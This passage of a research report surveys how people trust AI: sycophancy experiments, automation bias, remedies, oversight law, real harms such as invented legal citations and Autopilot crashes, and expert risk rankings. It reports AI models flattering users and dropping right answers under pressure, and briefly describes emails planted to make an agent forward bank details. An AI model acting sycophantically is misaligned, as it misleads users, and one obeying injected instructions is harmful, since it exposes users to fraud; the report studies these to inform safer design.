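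People also treat agreement between sources as a sign of accuracy. In the quiz tournament, teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both AI teammates gave the same right answer, but only 45% when the two disagreed and one was right. Agreement is good evidence if the sources are independent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a case where agreement was unrelated to accuracy. An AI system showed people a separate recommendation from each kind of data, along with its combined advice. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate recommendations agreed, but people followed it more often when the recommendations agreed.

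### Assistants that agree with the user

People also tend to give better ratings to assistants that agree with them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or endorses their views when it should disagree. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also had more confidence in its capability and reliability, so flattery affected their beliefs about its performance as well as their enjoyment of the conversation.

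People may trust an assistant less when it resists pressure to change a right answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and with two more flattering versions. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. The researchers then asked factual questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong or alternative answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

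Two hundred people then talked with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, they rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, and they found it less respectful and less satisfying. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so these ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, which the experiment did not separate from its willingness to disagree.

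Flattery seems to make AI more popular only up to a point. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the two flattering versions were no more popular than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people rated supportive responses above critical ones, but gave lower ratings once the flattery became obvious.

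Even so, many people choose a flattering assistant when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Developers who train or select models by user approval may therefore reward agreeableness at the expense of accuracy.

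### Judging AI by one's own answers

A user with no other way to check an assistant may compare its answers with their own. Suppose the user is right on 70% of two-option questions and the assistant on 90%, with independent errors. They will agree on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so a user who trusts their own judgement completely will think the assistant is right only 66% of the time. An assistant that always repeats the user's opinion will seem perfect to that user, although it is right only 70% of the time.

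People often overestimate their own judgement. When Jones and colleagues tried out their questions on 90 students, the students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64.3%. The researchers had looked for questions that people often get wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rejected the model's answer would have done slightly better by accepting it. They were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

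Knowing a subject helps, but it can also make people hold on to their mistakes. When one of a quiz team's two AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, and the strongest teams were especially prone to this. Overall, though, teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer from an AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 30 doctors reading heart traces, in which confidence predicted accuracy among cardiology specialists but not among the less specialized doctors.

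People who know a little about AI may be worse at judging when to trust it than people who know nothing about it. Romeo and Conti report an experiment with 9,000 people in which those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance between the two. Romeo and Conti suggest that people with moderate knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI.

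Three studies in the review found that people followed AI advice when it matched what they already believed, and found no general tendency to defer to AI. In one, participants used an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch. People who use advice this way can rely too much on a system when it confirms their prejudices and too little when it contradicts them, whatever they think of its overall accuracy.

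## What brings people's reliance closer to an AI's reliability?

Most remedies researchers have tested change how often people follow an AI, but few clearly help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They will reject 2 more wrong answers and 8 more right ones. A remedy improves resolution only if it affects people's reliance on right and wrong answers differently.

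Changing how much people rely on an AI overall can still help those who follow it far too often or too rarely. But a warning that suits this year's system may do harm once a more accurate system replaces it.

### Warnings and disclosed limits

A warning about AI errors can work in one experiment and fail in the next. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people play doctors and sort invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about 10, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

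The first experiment had 175 students. When the AI was wrong, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither message. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the samples where the AI was wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

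In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants received a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Those who were warned made errors on 17% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for the others. But in a repeat with 243 people, the error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, which is not a significant difference. People who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

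In the third experiment, after the AI's help ended, the error rates were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning, and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes on their own. The evidence is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

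In the first experiment, the messages made no difference when the AI was right. This looks like better resolution, but the task was so easy that people could ignore correct suggestions and still get the answer right. A warning might do more harm on a task where people need the AI's help. The group that saw no message estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, against a true rate of about 17%) but made the most errors by following the AI.

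More specific disclosure has also had little effect. In their skin lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to the AI. One had no examples, and others showed predictions in which the AI was confident, unconfident or both. The most detailed one also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

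Only this last version made a fairly consistent difference to how well people's ratings of each case matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures. On average, the choice of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in that match, while the set of cases people saw explained about 30%. Their judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the correct diagnoses. The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether disclosure changes people's decisions.

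### Confidence scores

Accurate confidence scores don't necessarily help people spot errors. An AI that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check. Another AI with the same accuracy might give two-thirds of its answers 95% confidence and the rest 50%. If those scores are accurate, users know to check the 50% answers first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

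*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better calibrated scores change people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. The original scores were already fairly accurate, so calibration had little to improve.

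Decisions did change when Nizri and colleagues further adjusted the displayed probabilities to account for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make choices under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula Nizri and colleagues used, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% like about 17%. They displayed more extreme numbers to cancel out this distortion. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, but their ratings of trust did not change.

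The researchers did not report whether following the predictions more closely improved people's decisions. The adjustment also shows users a number that differs from the AI's real estimate. Users who noticed that events with a displayed chance of 90% happened only 80% of the time might start to discount the scores.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Most explanations from an AI assistant give reasons for the answer but no quick way to test them, so they don't meet that condition.

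Links to sources seem more useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
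|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. People still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why the wrong answers were so convincing.

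The benefit also depends on good sources. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, whereas the EBU and BBC audit found that assistants' sourcing is often poor. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although this may be because careful people are more likely to click.

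Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. An assistant that pointed out such contradictions might help users more than one that wrote longer explanations.

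### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. In an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

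People who have already formed a view also tend to keep it when the AI is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using recorded decisions from ten datasets. In every dataset it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

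The improvement came mostly from siding with the AI more often. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Signal detection theory measures resolution as

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a *d′* of 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong. On these averages, *d′* is about 0.43 for people who receive advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, which is hardly better.

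In 100 typical cases, a person and the AI disagreed about 34 times, and the AI was right in 21 of them. People with AI advice resolved about 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly. Tie-breakers resolved about 21 correctly, which is about as many as always siding with the AI would have. Using tie-breakers is therefore only slightly better on average than relying on the AI alone, but it keeps a person's judgement independent and lets an organization save its best experts for disputed cases.

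Across 16 versions of AI advice with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

### Training

Short courses can change how people use an AI without making them much better at judging it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who attended a workshop were less likely than others to accept vague prompts for an AI assistant, and they asked more follow-up questions. But they were only slightly better at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones, and that difference could be due to chance. They did modestly better on the final science task, although both groups scored low.

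Training users can also improve the AI's advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant repeated some of the users' mistakes, which made both its advice and their final rankings worse. It copied fewer wrong rankings from users who had been taught how to prompt, but it still copied some.

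Feedback on real answers helped people in Jones and colleagues' experiment tell good assistants from bad ones. The evidence for longer training is weaker, since doctors with 20 hours of it still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Training that includes many answers, some of them wrong, and shows people the results may therefore work better than a lecture on automation bias.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who handles a case

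If people can't reliably judge each answer, an organization can let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when this is worthwhile and tested the approach on fact-checking (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, updated August 2026).

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated against known answers. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI.

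The overall results were similar, but they varied widely with the AI's estimate. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful knowledge. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. They could have matched it by following its answer every time, so they must have responded too little to its predictions. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated at 50%.

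People can respond too little because they distrust the AI or because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues separated these causes by estimating how much weight people gave to each kind of evidence. In a simple version of their model,

log-odds of final judgement = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from own evidence

If the two kinds of evidence are independent, both weights should be 1. Participants gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's estimate that a statement is true is 80%, and a person's own evidence suggests 30%. Weights of 1 give a 63% chance that the statement is true, so the person should answer "true", but the participants' weights give 44%, which leads to the answer "false".

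The researchers estimated from their full model that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Participants' own ratings also point to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

Experts may underrate the AI instead of overrating themselves. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, who judged their own evidence well but gave the AI too little weight. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the AI's track record might therefore help radiologists, while amateur fact-checkers may need to see how often they are wrong themselves.

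If an AI estimates that a statement is true with probability *x*, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best division of work lets the AI decide when that probability is higher than the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing *x*, and lets people decide the rest. For GPT-4o, this meant giving people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%.

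A second experiment in September 2024, with about 2,000 people, tested this policy against several others.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% |

The policy in the last row did best, but showing people the prediction in uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A prediction close to 50% contains little information. When people decided every case, hiding predictions to keep them working hard was not worthwhile, because seeing the predictions reduced their effort by only about a tenth.

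In a hypothetical example of the policy, an organization has 1,000 claims to check and knows from past cases how often its staff and the AI are each right.

| AI's confidence in its answer | Claims | AI alone correct | Staff with prediction correct | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 430 | AI |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 150 | AI |
| 55% | 300 | 165 | 195 | Staff |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 775 | 830 |

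The policy gets 830 claims right, more than the AI or the staff would alone, without making the staff any better at judging the AI. But this result depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. If the AI were right about only 85% of the claims it rated at 95%, it would get 425 of them right, fewer than the 430 the staff would. Even if its confidence is accurate, the 700 automated claims include 65 errors that no person sees.

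People have less to add when AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, got 86.4% of the statements right with web access. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's prediction, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. The statements were also politically neutral, and the results might differ where people care which answer is right.

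### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, at least two qualified people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

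These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The experiments suggest that being aware of an AI's errors does little to protect people from them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the people who had read the warning reported noticing errors in the AI's recommendations, but they still made eight times as many errors on the affected samples as people working alone. A company's staff might still miss many of a system's mistakes after a warning and a short course. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or specify which skills overseers need.

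Regulators could ask for evidence that human oversight works. A company could mix cases with known answers into its staff's normal work, then measure how many of the AI's errors they catch and how many of its right answers they reject. It could compare those results with those of the AI alone and of staff working without the AI. Such tests would be harder in hiring, where nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed.

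The rule requiring two people to verify a match is more promising, but only if they judge independently. In Skitka's study, students working in pairs with a computer aid made as many errors as students using the same aid alone. Asking each checker to compare the faces before seeing the AI's answer would be closer to the procedure Berger and colleagues tested.

Laws may also require human oversight for reasons other than accuracy. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, which limits how far an employer or a bank could use Agarwal and colleagues' policy. Courts can hold a person responsible for a decision, and someone who loses a job or a loan can ask that person to reconsider. Overseers need the time and authority to hear these appeals, even if they rarely catch the AI's errors when they first review a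 decision.

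## What harm has misplaced trust done in real use?

Court rulings and accident investigations have documented serious harm from misplaced trust in machines, including deaths. These cases show that people make the errors seen in experiments even when their livelihoods or lives depend on the result. But they rarely show how common the harm is, because nobody counts the uses in which nothing went wrong.

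### Invented citations in court

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents containing cases or quotations that an AI assistant had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 instances by 23 November 2026. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes an instance only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses false citations that no judge or opponent noticed.

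In February 2026 a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements (*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, 2026). The brief also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had upheld. The lawyer did not mention AI when the judges first asked her to explain, but they concluded that she had used it to write much or all of the brief and had not checked the result. Chief Judge Elrod explained that such errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases.

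Her side had won the appeal a month earlier, so the false quotations cost her money and wasted the court's time but didn't lose her the case. Other people may have lost more. In a 2023 case in Maine, a person without a lawyer cited two invented cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and imposed legal fees and costs, though the complaint might have failed anyway. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer.

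Elrod said in February that the problem was getting worse, but Charlotin's counts have fallen since, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second-quarter cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these, so he must have found many of the others months after the rulings.

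### Drivers who stopped watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| What the regulator concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
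| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The crash involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded because the cause was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on | 377 | 15 |
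| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, the regulator could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was more than ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had passed the car's own attention checks. NHTSA blamed the design for combining weak checks with a system that did a lot of the driving, and thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust it too much. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks. It had updated almost 99% of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the update is adequate. In September,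 a member of Congress was still asking the regulator to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

The findings are good evidence that drivers stopped paying attention while Autopilot was on, but weaker evidence that they did so because they trusted it. A driver may look at a phone because they believe the car will stop, or because they always look at their phone when they drive. The review also had no comparison group of similar drivers without Autopilot, so it can't show whether the system caused more crashes than it prevented.

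Even a full investigation can't always separate the causes of a crash. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Neither driver braked or steered away, though in both cases another driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles. The investigators found that both drivers relied too much on the system, but the driver in Philadelphia was also speeding, impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, so she might have crashed even without BlueCruise.

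First reports can be wrong about whether the system was in control. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that investigators found he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator to full speed.

### Officials who relied on a faulty computer system

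The best-known case of harm from trusting a computer in public administration involved Horizon, an accounting system without AI that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Its faults could make money appear to be missing from a branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that involved Horizon data. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

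Misplaced trust explains only part of this. The inquiry found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, yet the organization maintained that the system's data were always accurate. The courts, however, were required by English law for most of this period to presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had little access to the records that could have shown the faults. A person who challenges an AI system's decision could face the same difficulty if only the system's owner can inspect it.

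### Loss of skill

Relying on AI can also do harm later, if people lose the ability to work without it. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could also have changed between those periods. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof, and notes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is. For example, if doctors had only become used to waiting for the AI's prompts, they might recover quickly once they worked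 without it.

Even if the loss is real, it has to be weighed against what AI adds when it is available. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by *g* percentage points when doctors use it, while the habit of using it lowers their unaided rate by *l* points. If they use it in a share *f* of examinations, they find growths in more patients overall when

*f* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the Polish study, detection without AI fell by 6 points. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.8 and 14.4 points. The gain would outweigh the loss if doctors used AI in more than 41% of examinations, based on the first trial, or 29%, based on the second. These figures are rough because the studies had different patients and starting rates, and they assume that the benefit of AI doesn't shrink as doctors lose skill. A hospital that uses AI for nearly every patient may still do better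 overall, but it would be less prepared if the system failed.

### A trial without signs of copying

Doctors who are given a chatbot don't always start copying it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report, usually in about 15 seconds, before seeing the patient. For the other patients, the specialist got a report with only their age and sex.

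Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. A computer program did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences in the diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans that doctors recorded.

The chatbot's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on two-thirds of diagnoses. In most of the other cases the doctor had written no diagnosis to compare, and the two clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%. It is more likely that the doctors often reached the same conclusion independently than that they copied the chatbot, because their notes were much the same for patients who had never used it.

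The test could still have missed some over-reliance. A few wrong diagnoses copied from the chatbot would hardly change the overall pattern in 2,069 patients' notes, and the researchers did not compare how doctors acted when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. More than half of the specialists said the chatbot's preliminary diagnoses were among its most valuable features, so they probably used them. The trial makes wholesale copying unlikely, at least among specialists who examine the patient themselves.

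### Harm from too little trust

Distrust can kill people too. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill near Guam's airport, killing 228 people. A ground-based warning system, which was not AI, could have alerted air traffic controllers that the plane was too low, but the US aviation authority had restricted it because it gave too many false alarms. Investigators mainly blamed the crew but listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

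Cases in which people reject correct AI advice are harder to find than cases of over-reliance, but not necessarily rarer. An invented quotation that a lawyer trusted stays in a public document, whereas a doctor who dismisses a correct suggestion leaves at most a missed diagnosis, which nobody may ever connect with the advice.

Randomized trials can estimate this hidden loss. Based on the Swedish breast-screening trial, a programme that refused a similar AI system could find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, although no one could identify the women affected. The resulting harm is uncertain because, as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused problems.

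### Harm without a count of uses

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = number of uses × chance of harm per use × share of harm that someone records

Charlotin's data provide only the quarterly count, which fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If the use of AI in court filings grew by half over that time and courts caught the same share of errors, the chance that a filing made with AI contained an invented citation fell by 46%. If use stayed the same and the share of errors that courts caught fell by 19%, that chance didn't change.

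The size of the risk is just as uncertain, because the number of AI-assisted documents people have filed is unknown. Charlotin's database had 1,390 cases for 2026 by late November. That would be about 1 in 720 documents if people had filed a million, and 1 in 7 if they had filed 10,000. The true number is probably large and growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

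Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total isn't comparable with Charlotin's. Road safety data are incomplete. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The regulator therefore couldn't calculate how often cars crash with Autopilot on.

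Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking every item instead of waiting for complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were to works that don't exist. That is at least 0.13% of that year's references, and more if the 111 million include earlier years. Checks by journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the fake citations.

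This is a much better measure than a list of known cases, but it isn't an error rate for AI, because no one knows how many of the references came from an AI assistant. It also counts errors, not harm. A false reference may mislead a few readers or give a scientist undeserved credit, which is much less serious than a fatal crash.

### Giving an AI agent access to email and payments

In most of these cases a person could have stopped the error before it did harm, for example by looking up a quotation. Someone who lets an AI agent send email and make purchases may not get that chance, because the agent can act before they see the mistake. An agent can therefore do more damage than an equally reliable assistant. It might also act against its instructions, but misplaced trust can do harm even if the agent tries to do exactly what the user asked.

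Suppose an agent takes 30 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. It will make about nine mistakes a month. If the user approved every action and each check took a minute, they would spend 15 hours a month on approvals and probably start approving requests without reading them.

It makes more sense for users to check only the actions where a mistake could do serious harm. A user could let the agent reorder coffee but insist on approving a bank transfer. Email is harder to divide this way, because a short message can end a friendship or reveal a trade secret, and it has no dollar amount to indicate the risk.

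An agent's record on ordinary tasks can also be a poor guide to the risk of fraud. An attacker can send an email with instructions meant for the agent, such as a request to forward the user's bank details. An agent that handles 99% of normal messages correctly might still fall for a carefully written attack most of the time. Users who judge it by its everyday performance would then trust it too much when they could lose the most. Limiting how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay or contact reduces the damage even if the user doesn't notice the attack.

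Companies that run AI agents could measure harm better than courts or road safety regulators can. Their systems can log every payment and email, including the uneventful ones, so they could report how many out of every million actions users reversed or complained about. Such figures would still leave out mistakes that users never notice.

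## Which AI risks do experts and the public rank highest?

Experts and the public usually rank harm that people do with AI, such as cyberattacks and misinformation, above harm that AI systems might do on their own, though many in both groups also take the latter seriously. Misplaced trust in AI ranks well below the top, but its exact position depends on the question asked.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe by 2030

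*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks in three rounds, and 214 completed all three.

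The experts estimated how much harm each risk they knew about would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks, and pragmatic mitigation, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

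| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build or use weapons, including malware | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
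| Misalignment | AI pursuing goals that conflict with those of its designers or users | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The order within this table is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap, so the study can't establish which is the greater danger.

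Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the attack could count under three of them. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, so the experts' answers don't imply they thought a catastrophe was nearly certain.

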